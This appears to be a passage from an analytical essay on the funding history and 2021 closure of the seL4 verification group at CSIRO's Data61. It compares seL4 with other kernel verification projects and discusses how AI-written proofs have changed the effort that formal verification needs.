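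The government expected NICTA to rely on private money and competitive grants, but the same budget cut those grants. It cancelled that year's round for new Cooperative Research Centres and forecast a 9.3% fall in the ARC's research support for 2015–16. Hugh Durrant-Whyte, NICTA's chief executive, doubted that private money could fill the gap. Even if half of NICTA's income came from licences and selling companies, he said, somebody would still have to pay for the research behind them. The CSIRO Staff Association, the agency's union, quoted him in its account of the merger.

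CSIRO was in a weak position to rescue NICTA, because the budget had also cut CSIRO's research funding, by A$111.4 million. Talks about a merger began later in 2014, and ministers announced it on 28 August 2015. In a statement published by CSIRO (2015), Malcolm Turnbull promised that Data61 would produce "focussed research that will deliver strong economic returns". Neither the ministers nor Adrian Turner, the technology entrepreneur they had chosen to lead Data61, said how much money it would have or how many researchers would stay. *CSIRO and NICTA merge into Data61* (Head, 2015) remarked on the lack of detail.

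On the day of the announcement, NICTA's members adopted a new constitution that gave CSIRO control. CSIRO's *Annual Report 2015–16* (2016) records that NICTA brought A$30.5 million in cash into CSIRO's consolidated accounts. CSIRO had earlier signalled that up to 200 of NICTA's 350 staff could lose their jobs, according to iTnews' *NICTA no more as CSIRO takes over*. In the end there were 13 redundancies, three of them forced. The union partly credited the smaller number to new funding from the government's National Innovation and Science Agenda, announced in late 2015.

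Those 13 redundancies don't include people whose fixed-term contracts simply ran out, and the seL4 group had many of them.

### The first losses, 2016–2017

Heiser's fullest account is on his blog, microkerneldude. He says that outside contracts paid for much of the group, so it had hired many people for fixed terms, while most of Data61's other staff had continuing posts. Data61 had to save money from the start, and letting fixed-term contracts expire was the easiest way because it avoided redundancies.

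Management justified the cuts by pointing to a "funding cliff". DARPA's HACMS programme was due to end in early 2017, and other projects finished around the same time. Heiser expected new contracts within a year or so and had built up a reserve to pay people until then. He says CSIRO's management took the whole reserve as soon as the group joined. A middle manager who knew this later told him he "should have planned better".

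The core team lost more than a quarter of its staff in about a year. In April 2017 the head of the DARPA office responsible for this kind of research wrote to Data61 to plead for the group's funding, with little effect. The group then finished an important project very late, and Heiser blames the delay on the departures.

The funding gap turned out to be short. From the second quarter of 2017 the group knew it would win several large projects. A reserve might therefore have prevented most of the losses, if it was as large as Heiser suggests.

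CSIRO's management probably saw the matter differently. CSIRO itself ran a deficit of A$56.6 million in 2015–16, and separation and redundancy costs across CSIRO and its subsidiaries rose from A$1.4 million to A$29.0 million in one year. Chief executive Larry Marshall announced more than 300 further job losses over two years, in line with a strategy of commercialising more research (iTnews' *CSIRO to cut 300 more jobs, Data61 affected*). An organisation in that position has reason to pool its cash, because one group's savings could pay for posts elsewhere, and a manager could not be sure that the seL4 group would get its next contracts.

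Heiser also believes that his group was "probably hit hardest", but that is uncertain because other parts of Data61 lost people too. iTnews' *CSIRO cuts 15 jobs from lab that invented wi-fi* describes cuts to a communications group at the Marsfield laboratory in Sydney. In Computerworld's *CSIRO's Data61 celebrates first year of operations*, Data61's chief executive called the period a "transition year" in which it had consolidated 13 streams of work.

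### First claim on new grants

From late 2016 Heiser looked for a way to move the group to UNSW or into a company. He had put nearly all his outside income into NICTA and then Data61, so he controlled little money at the university, and he soon spent it on a few people whom Data61 would not keep. He therefore needed a large new project to pay the salaries before he could move the group.

In late 2017 he had a large project ready to take to UNSW. Data61 then agreed to working conditions he could accept, and in return he gave CSIRO a right of first refusal on any outside money it was eligible to hold. He could take that money elsewhere only if CSIRO declined it.

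CSIRO could not apply for ARC grants, so UNSW held them and hired people to work on them. The group moved staff between projects as needed, and CSIRO and UNSW settled the difference in salaries every quarter. Data61 also had a headcount limit, so the group hired all its new people through UNSW, even those who worked mainly on CSIRO's projects. Heiser says management explicitly approved this.

The arrangement worked while money was plentiful, but it left some jobs at UNSW dependent on Data61's promise to pay for them. When several projects neared their end with no new ones ready to start, Data61 again stopped renewing contracts and replacing people who left. In September 2020 it told UNSW that it would no longer pay for the staff the university had hired on its behalf, some of them for several years. UNSW had to find other money for them or make them redundant.

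The government was cutting CSIRO's funding at the time, and CSIRO had announced that it would manage without sacking people. Heiser thinks CSIRO passed the redundancies to its partner. He thought UNSW had grounds to sue because it held written commitments, though he adds that he is not a lawyer.

### The returned Air Force money

Heiser says the group also lost a grant because of the right of first refusal. The grant was for a project on time protection, a way to stop one program from learning another's secrets by measuring how long operations take. The ARC had awarded the project about two-thirds of the money requested. In 2019 the US Air Force's Asian research office, AOARD, offered to cover part of the shortfall, with one year of funding and the option of two more. UNSW already ran the project, but Heiser had to offer the AOARD money to CSIRO, which accepted it.

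AOARD extended the grant in October 2020. CSIRO invoiced for the second year's funding and received it, then decided a few weeks later to give it back. Heiser asked CSIRO to pass the grant to UNSW instead, as it had once done with Intel money for a colleague elsewhere. CSIRO refused, and the project lost the funding.

He complained formally on 1 December 2020, and CSIRO dismissed the complaint on 4 March 2021. CSIRO said he had weakened his case by not accepting an introduction to AOARD, which had funded his group for years and which he was already in contact with.

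Heiser calls CSIRO's justification for the decision dishonest but reports no other reason. One possible reason is cost, because a grant that covers only part of a project leaves the host to pay for the rest. That would explain why CSIRO didn't want the grant, but not why it refused to transfer it.

### May 2021

On 17 May 2021 Data61's managers presented a new strategy to all staff, and that week they told the seL4 group that it would close. The news became public on 21 May. InnovationAus reported that up to 70 people at Data61 could lose their positions and that CSIRO planned to create about 100 new ones. Headcount would return to its earlier level within two years. The new strategy centred on artificial intelligence, for which the government had just announced A$124 million.

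Heiser (2021) writes in *Dishonest and Contradictory* that the group had once been by far the largest in Data61, but by then had about 14 full-time staff at CSIRO and the equivalent of another six at UNSW.

CSIRO or other sources confirm the closure and the reasons for it, but much of the earlier history rests on Heiser's word:

| Event | Evidence other than Heiser's account |
|---|---|
| CSIRO takes the group's reserve, 2016 | CSIRO's accounts include NICTA's cash but give no figure for the group |
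| The group loses over a quarter of its core team, 2016–17 | none |
| CSIRO gets first claim on new grants, late 2017 | none |
| CSIRO stops paying for UNSW staff, September 2020 | InnovationAus reports that the team shrank during the year before May 2021 |
| CSIRO returns the Air Force money, late 2020 | none |
| The group still has outside contracts, June 2021 | Marshall's evidence to the Senate |
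| CSIRO disbands the group, May 2021 | CSIRO's own statements |

Heiser says that witnesses and documents support everything he presents as fact. He also waived his right to privacy over the documents so that anyone could request them under Australia's freedom of information law. Inventing the main events would have been a considerable risk. But the documents might also give CSIRO's reasons, which he had little incentive to present sympathetically.

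Later departures from Data61 make Heiser's account of the contracts more plausible. The CSIRO Staff Association reports in *CSIRO pulls the plug on Data61 with manufacturing amalgamation* (2026) that about 120 people left between July 2024 and late 2025, 42 of them because their fixed-term contracts were not renewed. The union calls these losses "shadow cuts". This resembles how Heiser says CSIRO reduced its staff in 2016 and 2020.

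### CSIRO's reasons

CSIRO gave several explanations for the closure within a few weeks. Its spokesperson told the press that formal methods were a mature area of technology, and that the group's work was "now well supported outside the organisation" (iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*). CSIRO told the group's staff by email that their work did not fit the three goals of the new strategy. In a notice to the unions, it said that Data61 would leave areas that lacked "critical mass", were behind the scientific frontier or had too little market demand.

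Marshall gave the fullest public explanation at a Senate hearing on 3 June 2021, in reply to questions from Senator Anthony Chisholm. He said the technology was "very mature and it's open source", so it was hard to see how it could build an industry in Australia or benefit the country. He said artificial intelligence was CSIRO's priority and offered "greater national benefit". The CSIRO Staff Association's *CSIRO chief executive justifies Data 61 job cuts* (2021) and Heiser's *There's more to it, Dr Marshall!* (2021) both quote these words.

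Sadler reported in *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped* that Marshall also said CSIRO doubted the group could form a company in Australia. Marshall regretted that Qualcomm had paid only a one-time fee for technology that went into two billion mobile devices. He was confusing seL4 with the group's older kernel, which Qualcomm had in fact received under a free licence.

Chisholm asked what CSIRO was spending to protect systems such as autonomous cars from hackers. CSIRO replied in writing that it could not give an accurate figure, because security was part of larger projects. It listed eight areas of relevant work, including defences against phishing and methods for detecting fake news. Heiser thought only two of the eight were even loosely connected to the question.

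### Was the work finished?

The main dispute is about the word "mature". seL4 was mature as a product, and Heiser agrees that it was good enough for real systems. But in *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done*, he argues that the research was far from complete. He compares CSIRO's claim to calling combustion engines a solved problem once somebody had shown they could power a car.

He lists three large gaps in what the team could prove about the kernel:

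- **Timeliness.** A car or an aircraft runs urgent tasks beside software that nobody has verified. The group had designed a new version of seL4 to keep such software from delaying the urgent tasks, and was still verifying it. It had no money to develop methods for proving that a whole system meets its deadlines.
- **Timing leaks.** The group had designed mechanisms for time protection and shown that they could work on suitable hardware, but current processors were deficient. Extending the mechanisms to the many systems that need them was also unfunded.
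- **Several processors.** The group believed it knew how to verify a version of seL4 that runs on more than one processor core, but it needed funding to do so.

Verifying device drivers, file systems and applications cheaply was another open problem. These gaps make it hard to defend the claim that the whole field was mature. CSIRO's claim is more reasonable if it referred only to the kernel, though even there new features and processors kept requiring more proof work.

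The work on time protection had also won three best-paper awards by May 2021, which is evidence against the group having fallen behind scientifically. In an internal review about four years earlier, Bob Williamson, then Data61's chief scientist, rated the seL4 group as one of six top-quality groups. A later external review, however, included remarks about living off the past, some apparently aimed at the group. Heiser says managers had told groups to present only their past impact and had removed the seL4 group's current research and plans from its talk.

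### Did seL4 serve the national interest, or AI?

Marshall's argument about national benefit is stronger than the argument about maturity, and some of Heiser's evidence supports it. To show that makers of AI systems wanted seL4, Heiser quotes the self-driving company Ghost Locomotion, the electric-car makers Li Auto and NIO, and Horizon Robotics, which makes computing platforms for AI, all based abroad. Their statements show demand, and they contradict the notice to the unions if CSIRO meant that test to apply to seL4. But an Australian minister could fairly ask why Australian taxpayers should pay for research that foreign car makers could use for free.

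As benefits to Australia, Heiser cites several young Australian companies and secure communication devices from Penten, a Canberra firm. The Australian Army used the devices daily. Australia's defence department was also funding a project to protect critical infrastructure with seL4. Heiser doesn't put a value on these benefits, and he admits that economic impact is hard to measure.

If open-source work counts against a research group because anyone can use it, as under Marshall's test, a public institute has little reason to publish a proof or keep it up to date. The Productivity Commission had taken nearly the opposite view to Marshall's in 2007.

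The dispute is partly about what counts as AI work. Managers told staff that Data61 would continue cybersecurity work only where it protected AI or used it. Heiser replied that seL4 does protect AI systems, since HACMS had already tested it on an autonomous helicopter and army trucks. He also objected that Data61 was keeping its blockchain research, which had less to do with AI. CSIRO could answer that a kernel isolates an AI program in the same way as any other program, so kernel research is not AI research. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't explain why Data61 kept the blockchain research.

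Heiser also saw a contradiction between "well supported outside" and a lack of market demand. The notice to the unions joined its conditions with "and/or", so CSIRO may have had only one of them in mind for seL4. The complaint about critical mass is harder to defend, because on Heiser's figures the group still had the equivalent of 20 people, and it was this small partly because CSIRO had stopped renewing contracts.

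CSIRO was entitled to choose AI over operating systems, and much of its funding had no conditions preventing this. NICTA's managers had the same freedom under its block grant and used it to let the original proof run more than a year late. Broad institutional funding protects a long project only while the people in charge want to continue it.

### The UNSW rescue

CSIRO had given UNSW no warning, but less than two weeks after the announcement, the university's School of Computer Science and Engineering promised to fund the group until the end of 2021. Heiser told iTnews the money was a "very important buffer" while he looked for new projects. iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline* also reported that Li Auto and A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency, had shown interest in acquiring the team.

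The remaining contracts added urgency. Data61 had told its partners it was committed to delivering current projects, although it was closing the only group that could do the work. One partner ended a multi-million-dollar project after paying for most of it. The project was part of the contract that Heiser had kept at Data61 in 2017 in return for better conditions, and the shrinking team was already badly behind on it. The other contracts moved to UNSW.

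*TS in 2022* (Heiser, 2022) describes how UNSW's funding bridged a gap in the group's staffing between the end of its CSIRO jobs and the arrival of new money. Heiser had expected to find enough project money within 6 to 12 months, but he found it sooner, and raised more in the ten months after the closure than in any earlier year. He thinks the group would have died without UNSW's funding, because most members had other job offers within days.

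Many people took those offers anyway, and the group lost much of its experience in operating systems. An unusually large number of good students and new graduates replaced them. Heiser thought the newcomers would learn quickly, but the group had once spent a year training a single programmer to work with proofs, so losing experienced people must have hurt it.

UNSW also gave Heiser control over the money he raised, whereas at CSIRO he had lost control of a grant once it arrived. At the university he always knew how much he had, and he could again build up a reserve without a parent organisation's managers deciding what to do with it.

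### Proofcraft, Kry10 and the seL4 Foundation

The group's leading proof engineers had already left. In April 2021, a month before the announcement, they founded Proofcraft, a verification company. Others joined Kry10, which builds products on seL4. Peter Chubb, a long-serving systems engineer, left in the same month, and Heiser used some of his remaining university money to hire him at UNSW.

A year earlier, in April 2020, the group had helped set up the seL4 Foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. According to FST Media, the seL4 Foundation's purpose is to fund and steer the kernel's development independently and neutrally. June Andronick, who then led the group at Data61, described it as a forum for developers.

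The foundation also protected seL4 against a change of mind at CSIRO. Heiser called the foundation "a wise move in hindsight" when the closure came. Vanessa Teague, a researcher at the Australian National University who had no part in the dispute, told InnovationAus she was glad of the foundation because it meant seL4 did not have to depend on "the vagaries of government funding".

The foundation prepared the group well for the loss of its main employer, but it may also have made the closure easier, because CSIRO could plausibly say that the foundation and its member companies would look after the kernel.

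### Who pays for seL4 now

Before the closure, one group did nearly everything for seL4, including research, engineering, proofs and support. In March 2022 Heiser described a new division of the work. The UNSW group led the research, funded mostly by government organisations, some of which he could not yet name. Companies did most of the development and deployment at their own expense. The UNSW group and Proofcraft shared the technical leadership.

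Heiser preferred this arrangement. He wrote that the pressure to earn revenue at Data61 had pushed the group too far towards short-term engineering. With companies doing that work, the group could return to research. He also noted that people who left the group now often joined other organisations working on seL4, whereas in the past the project had usually lost them.

It is less clear who pays to keep the proofs up to date. A company has reason to fund a proof for the processor in its own product, and an agency such as DARPA may fund a new feature for a particular vehicle. Neither has as much reason to pay for general repairs to the proofs, since those also help every other user, including competitors who contribute nothing. The seL4 Foundation is the natural body to spread that cost, because its members share an interest in a kernel whose proofs still hold, but membership is voluntary.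 In 2021 Heiser was asking supporters to join or to give money and staff time directly, which suggests the foundation's income was then small compared with the need.

Heiser wrote his description within a year of the closure, and the shares may have changed by 2026. The division still has an advantage over the arrangement at Data61, because no single funder can now end all the work on seL4 at once. Its disadvantage is that nobody is obliged to pay for all of that work.

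### CSIRO's own money

Data61 remained unstable under CSIRO's new strategy. In March 2024 its leaders told staff that a funding shortfall could mean an operating reduction of up to 20%. About 120 departures followed, and early-career researchers were the largest group. In April 2026 CSIRO confirmed that it would merge Data61 with its manufacturing unit to form a new unit called Technology, expected to start in May. CSIRO says the merger will strengthen collaboration, while the union links it to budget pressure.

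Heiser had predicted in November 2021 that Data61 would close or be completely rebuilt, perhaps within five years. He was right about the timing, but he expected the cause to be poor research, and the reports from 2026 mostly describe a shortage of money.

The science minister told the Senate Economics Legislation Committee that the government gives CSIRO about A$1 billion a year (*Proof Committee Hansard*, 2026). That is about a third more than the A$750 million it gave in 2015–16, before inflation. CSIRO's managers blame their difficulties on decades of underinvestment in buildings and equipment. The government announced another A$278 million in 2025, and the May 2026 budget added A$387.4 million over four years.

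CSIRO is still cutting 300 to 350 research roles. It expects its average staffing to fall from 5,300 in 2025–26 to 5,100 a year later. It has also said that, on top of those savings, it needs at least A$80 million to A$135 million more every year for a decade. The new budget money is about A$97 million a year, within that range, but it lasts only four of the ten years. About A$38 million of it is for a disease research centre.

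If the seL4 group had stayed at Data61, it would have faced this round of cuts too. Many of its people would probably still have been on fixed-term contracts, which CSIRO could again have let expire.

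## Did verification projects funded in other ways do worse?

Several did, but their funding explains only part of the difference. The German government spent €14.8 million on Verisoft, a four-year project. Its proof was larger than seL4's but covered a computer system that few people outside the project were likely to use. Researchers at Microsoft verified a set of secure applications with about 3 person-years of work. Some industrial projects took far more effort than seL4 because their goal was a proof about one particular system.

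### The selection problem

seL4 and CompCert are well known because their proofs succeeded. Studying only those two shows what successful projects had in common, but not whether failed projects had the same things. Suppose nine other institutes had each used a block grant to pay for a kernel proof, and all nine had given up. NICTA's history would read exactly as it does now, yet a block grant would have been a poor bet.

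Surveys of verified software do not solve this problem. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) analyses just over 30 of the 65 candidate systems it found. It includes only systems that were verified and deployed, so it would miss a project that ran out of money halfway. It also defines deployment loosely, counting software that anyone could download from the web. Its main table lists the effort for most systems but not who paid.

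Histories of kernel verification include unfinished projects, but only those whose teams published something. They too cover methods more than funding, so the comparison below is more reliable on effort and results than on funding.

| Project | Home or payer | Duration | Effort | Result | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Secure Unix | UCLA | results 1977–1980 | 4–5 py | 20% of code proofs | none known |
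| PSOS | SRI International | 1973–1983 | | design, no code proofs | methods and tools |
| KIT | William Bevier | by 1987 | | full proof of a tiny kernel | none known |
| Verisoft | German government | four years from 2003 | 30 py (public part) | about 75% of proofs by 2008 | tools |
| Verisoft XT | German government | three years from 2007 | 1.5 py listed for each of two products | parts of both products | none known for the proofs |
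| CertiKOS | Yale | | 1 py, then 2 py | full proofs of small kernels | listed as deployed |
| Ironclad | Microsoft | | 3 py | full proofs of applications | listed as deployed |

### Kernel proofs before seL4

The team behind UCLA Secure Unix wanted to put a verified kernel under the standard Unix interface. Its kernel offered much the same services as a modern microkernel. The team wrote 90% of the specifications, and this alone exposed significant security errors. The code proofs went so badly that the team advised others to wait for better tools. The finished system was up to ten times slower than ordinary Unix, which the team blamed on its compiler and the time spent switching between programs.

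The PSOS project lasted longer but proved less. SRI International, a Californian research institute, began the design in 1973, according to *PSOS Revisited* (Neumann and Feiertag, 2003). The design had 17 layers, from hardware up to applications, and the team intended the bottom six to be hardware. In ten years of support, the team proved only a few simple illustrative properties and did not produce a verified system. But later secure systems borrowed the design method, and some of the work led to PVS, a theorem prover that researchers still used in the 2000s.

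KIT succeeded because Bevier kept it very small. It had 620 lines of assembly, of which about 300 were instructions, and it ran a fixed number of tasks that could not share memory. He later helped write a formal description of Mach, a much larger microkernel, but did not prove its code correct. More than a decade passed before anyone made another large attempt.

Some attempts after 2000 also failed. VFiasco, which began in 2001 at universities in Dresden and Nijmegen, tried to verify an existing microkernel written in C++. It first had to define the meaning of C++, a large and untidy language. A follow-up project, Robin, ended in April 2008 with about 70% of a high-level specification for a different kernel. Alkassar et al. note that Robin's researchers reported proofs for only small portions of the code. The designers of another kernel, Coyotos, decided to create a new programming language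 for it and had published no proofs about the kernel by 2008.

### Verisoft: a large proof with little use

Verisoft started in 2003 with the goal of proving a whole computer correct, from the processor's logic gates through a compiler, a kernel and a simple operating system to an email program. About 30 person-years went into the public part, and the project also did confidential work for companies. The compiler alone had 1,500 lines of code and 85,000 lines of proof. Trustworthy Systems cites a total of about 245,000 proof steps and calls Verisoft's the only formal proof it knew of that was larger than seL4's.

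Hardly anyone could use the result, because the software ran only on VAMP, a processor that existed in silicon but had no significant market. Speed was not a goal either. Wolfgang Paul, the project's scientific director, said in 2008 that a hundredfold slowdown was acceptable if it made verification easier. The seL4 team aimed for a kernel within 10% of the speed of the fastest existing kernels of its type.

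Verisoft did not lack money. In 2008 Heiser estimated that the seL4 kernel and its proof would together cost A$4–5 million. Verisoft's grant in euros was numerically about three times the upper figure, and a euro was worth more than an Australian dollar, but the grant also covered far more than a kernel. The two projects lasted about the same time. The difference in how much their results were used came mostly from what the two teams chose to build.

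Part of Verisoft's work did reach users through seL4. Norbert Schirmer, a Verisoft researcher, built a general environment in Isabelle for verifying programs, and the seL4 team used it for its proofs about C code. Verisoft was therefore a better investment than it would look if judged only by its own system.

### Verisoft XT and commercial code

The successor project, Verisoft XT, corrected the choice of target by aiming to verify systems that companies used. It began in 2007 with three years of funding from the German research ministry, according to DFKI's *Verisoft XT*. Its targets included Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs several operating systems on one machine, and PikeOS, the German company SYSGO's microkernel for aircraft and other embedded systems.

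The teams used VCC, a Microsoft tool. A programmer writes a contract for each function, stating what must be true before and after it runs, and an automatic prover tries to show that the code satisfies the contract. Writing the contracts takes effort, but nobody has to write the proof steps.

The PikeOS project aimed to prove every system call correct, according to *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015). *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (Baumann, Beckert and colleagues, 2012) reports that the team verified core parts of the kernel, several thousand lines including the contracts. The researchers could not change the code to make proofs easier because SYSGO's customers already relied on PikeOS. The seL4 team, by contrast, had designed its kernel and its proof together.

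Baumann and colleagues concluded that writing specifications had become harder than doing the proofs. One of their examples is a system call that changes a thread's priority and returns the old one. The kernel can interrupt the call, and another thread can change the priority before the call records it, so the caller may get an unexpected answer. The manual did not mention this case, but a formal specification has to cover it.

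Hyper-V was much bigger. Microsoft Research's *VCC* puts it at about 60,000 lines, while Huang and colleagues count 105,000. Alkassar et al. finished a proof of a much simplified "baby" hypervisor, but described the proof of Hyper-V as still "being attempted". The kernel-specific work on seL4 took about 1.5 person-years per thousand verified lines. At that rate Hyper-V would have needed at least 90 person-years, or 30 people for the whole three years. VCC automated more of the work than Isabelle did, but probably not enough to close that gap.

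Huang and colleagues nevertheless list Hyper-V as verified and deployed, with an effort of 1.5 person-years. That much work can cover only a small part of the code. Companies sell both products, but a reader of the survey could easily think the proofs were complete.

Germany has since returned to funding verification, with a longer timeline. The Cyberagentur, a federal agency for cybersecurity research, is spending about €42 million over four years on verified hardware and software, including further development of seL4. It also announced that it would join the seL4 Foundation (Cyberagentur, 2025). In *Secure systems*, the agency says that it expects the basic research to take five to ten years and that it already plans a follow-up project.

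### Small teams and company money

CertiKOS, a kernel from Yale, is the strongest evidence that a kernel proof doesn't need seL4's budget. Huang and colleagues list 1 person-year for a 3,000-line version and 2 person-years for a 6,500-line version. Both are far below even the 8 person-years that seL4's team forecast for repeating its own project. CertiKOS's proof also covered multicore processors, which seL4's did not.

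Heiser and colleagues replied that CertiKOS is a simpler and more restricted kernel that gave up speed to make the proof easier. Their reply is plausible, though they were defending their own kernel, because most of the effort on seL4 went into its invariants and a simpler kernel has fewer of them. The Yale group also had seL4's published methods available from the start.

Microsoft's Ironclad was similar in size and took similar effort. The University of Washington's *Lecture* on verification gives 3 person-years for 6,500 lines. Huang and colleagues give the same effort but 85,000 lines, probably because they counted proofs or generated code. Ironclad's researchers wrote it in Dafny, a language in which programs include their own specifications, and left most of the proof steps to an automatic prover. IronFleet, a related Microsoft project, extended the approach to programs that run across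 several machines. According to Heiser and colleagues, the proofs for both assume the network drivers and communication work correctly.

Microsoft employed these researchers, so this was company funding, but it probably worked more like Inria's than AbsInt's, because a firm with a research laboratory pays its staff whether or not a customer has asked for the result. The low figures also leave out the effort of building the tools. Ironclad relied on Z3, an automatic prover that served many other projects, whereas seL4's team had spent 9 person-years building equivalent tools for itself.

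Amazon's verification of its encryption library, s2n, took more effort per line than the first seL4 proof. Verifying about 700 lines of s2n took over 3 person-years, or more than 4 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 2.7 for the whole of the first seL4 proof. Amazon already had the library and could use a proof about one critical part as soon as it was done.

Huang and colleagues also list industrial projects far larger than seL4. Verifying the software for Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, took 250 person-years for 150,000 lines of code. Verifying iFACTS, a system for British air traffic control, took more than 50 person-years. Each project verified a specific system whose owner needed it to be correct. They show that industry would pay for verification, even when it took ten times the effort of the first seL4 proof. There seems to be no record of a company paying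 in advance for a verified kernel meant for everybody.

### Do longer grants lead to better research?

The best-known study of this question comes from the life sciences. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; journal version 2011) compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, with holders of ordinary National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants.

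HHMI appoints researchers for about five years and usually renews them at least once. It lets them change direction and gives anyone it drops two more years of money to wind down or find another funder. The typical NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a stated project and was hard to renew after a failure.

The study covered 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. The economists compared them with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields, who still depended on the NIH for funding. They used each person's record to estimate how likely HHMI was to appoint them, and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI's choices. They excluded people with no good match, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners, and compared how much each group's output changed after the appointment date.

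HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than any of their earlier work. The two groups performed similarly for about three years, and the gap opened only after four or five, so a funder that judged the programme at the end of a three-year grant would have found no difference.

The design has several weaknesses:

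- HHMI chose its scientists, and its juries may have spotted promise that the publication record did not show.
- HHMI scientists had more money, and per dollar they published no more papers than the others.
- The programme combined long terms with freedom, good feedback and prestige, so the study cannot isolate the effect of length.
- All the scientists were exceptional, and Azoulay and colleagues say it is unclear whether the scheme would work on a larger scale.

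The blog Nintil calls the effect "huge, perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that such an elite scheme can expand. That suspicion is reasonable for a study of 73 people, but it is not an alternative estimate of the effect. Azoulay and colleagues also cite two studies that point the same way. One found that company laboratories whose heads had more long-term pay produced more heavily cited patents, and the other found that start-ups with patient investors were more innovative.

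The study applies better to the start of CompCert than to seL4's proof. HHMI's freedom encouraged people to try new topics, and Leroy was also trying a new topic when he modelled a single optimisation in his spare time. Once the seL4 team had chosen its kernel, it needed to keep working in one direction for four years, and the study did not measure that.

Short grants can also allow risky work. Azoulay and colleagues describe how Mario Capecchi applied to the NIH in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers thought the third, changing chosen genes in mammalian cells, was not worth pursuing. The NIH funded the grant anyway, and Capecchi put almost all his effort into that project. It worked within four years, and he later won a Nobel prize for it. He said his funding would have ended abruptly if the project had not worked.

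### Target, tools and people

Funding has at least three rivals as an explanation of why seL4 and CompCert succeeded, and each gets some support from the failed projects.

The size of the target mattered a great deal, as did whether researchers could change it or verify it in parts. In his 2008 talk, Heiser's first condition for success was a tractable system of no more than about 10,000 lines. KIT, CertiKOS and Ironclad were all below that limit, and Hyper-V was far above it. But small size did not guarantee success, since the UCLA kernel and PikeOS were small too. The seL4 team could also redesign its kernel whenever a proof showed a problem, which the PikeOS researchers could not do. CompCert also benefited because Leroy could prove one pass at a time.

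Funders had some influence over this. NICTA paid for both the kernel and the proof, so one organisation could decide to change either. The German ministry's money for Verisoft XT went to existing commercial products, which were more relevant to industry but harder to verify. But a funder cannot supply the judgement to pick a good target. Verisoft had more money than seL4, and its researchers still chose a target poorly suited to practical use.

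Better proof assistants explain why the seL4 proof came when it did. The UCLA team had tried much the same kind of proof, with the same layered approach, but found the tools inadequate. In 2005 Tuch, Klein and Heiser argued in *OS Verification -- Now!* that verification had become feasible because theorem provers had matured and fast kernels had become small enough. The seL4 team finished its proof four years later. Tools do not explain why seL4 found more users than Verisoft, because both teams used Isabelle in the same years.

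Public money paid for much of this progress, but over decades and mostly through other projects. NICTA could not have bought a mature Isabelle in 2004 at any price, but it could pay people to adapt Isabelle. Heiser thought it essential that his team had the source code and could fix the tool's limitations itself. He also said that Isabelle's developers at the Technical University of Munich helped a lot.

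Staff continuity is harder to compare because histories of the other projects rarely record who left. Klein and Andronick, who worked on the first seL4 proof, were still publishing on the kernel in 2020, and Leroy has led CompCert throughout. The best evidence that continuity matters comes from seL4, where Data61 let contracts expire and a later project finished very late.

Of the three explanations, funders can influence this one most directly. A permanent post or a reserve lets a person stay with a proof, though it does not guarantee it. Project funding tends to move people to the next stated task. About a quarter of Verisoft's proofs were still unfinished in 2008, and the single theorem about the whole computer had not appeared. By then the ministry was already paying for Verisoft XT, whose main targets were Hyper-V and PikeOS.

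## Have AI-written proofs shortened the years of funding needed?

AI-written proofs have probably reduced the years of funding needed when people already know what they want to prove. In 2026, two researchers directing AI systems verified a small operating-system kernel in 102 days, and one expert moved CompCert's proofs to a different proof assistant in about six weeks. The saving is less clear for the work that comes before a proof, such as writing the specification. Nobody seems to have repeated the whole seL4 proof with AI, so any figure for what it would cost today is an estimate.

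### Tests on single seL4 theorems

Researchers often use seL4 to test AI systems that write proofs. They take a theorem that the seL4 team stated and proved, and ask the system for its own proof, which Isabelle checks.

AI success rates at proving theorems vary widely. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports a best average of 27% in Selene, an earlier test on 340 theorems, and 52% for its own system, a model small enough to run on local machines. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes two general-purpose models that failed on a seL4 theorem because neither could correctly use wp, a proof command specific to this kind of work. The paper's own system proved up to 78% of the theorems in its test. A trained model proposes each step, and ordinary software repairs rejected steps and removes dead ends. The tests did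 not all use the same theorems, so the rise from 27% to 78% is only a rough sign of progress.

These rates measure only proof writing, because the theorem and its supporting lemmas already existed. The seL4 proofs have been public since 2014, so a model may have trained on them. The theorems a system fails to prove are probably the ones that took people longest. *PROMISE* (2026), which tests on 223 seL4 theorems, counted about 67,000 theorem-style declarations in the seL4 proofs. A system that could prove 78% of them would still leave about 15,000 for people to prove.

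### Kernels and compilers

Recent projects mostly use agents, which are AI systems that work for hours at a time, editing files, running the proof assistant and correcting their own errors. The developers of F*, a language for writing programs together with proofs, say in *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* that this kind of automation largely became a reality in late 2025.

The strongest example is xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe verifying its 6,657 lines with agents. Their theorem is about the machine code, so nobody needs to trust the compiler. It covers several processor cores, the disk driver, the file system and power failures, none of which the first seL4 proof covered. For example, if a user types "echo hello world", the system can reply only with "hello world" or one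 of a few listed errors. The theorem does not guarantee that the system replies at all, and it does not rule out one program obtaining another's secret data.

The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. They paid less than $3,000 for AI subscriptions, plus the cost of several cloud machines. If both worked on the proof full time, the effort was about 0.6 person-years, or roughly one-thirtieth of the effort per line of code that the first seL4 proof took. At the $200,000 per person-year that Ganssle used for seL4, their time cost over $100,000, far more than the AI subscriptions.

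That comparison is too favourable to AI because the kernel and a formal model of the processor already existed, and the proof used Iris, a mature framework for reasoning about programs that run at the same time. The seL4 team had to design its kernel and build many of its tools.

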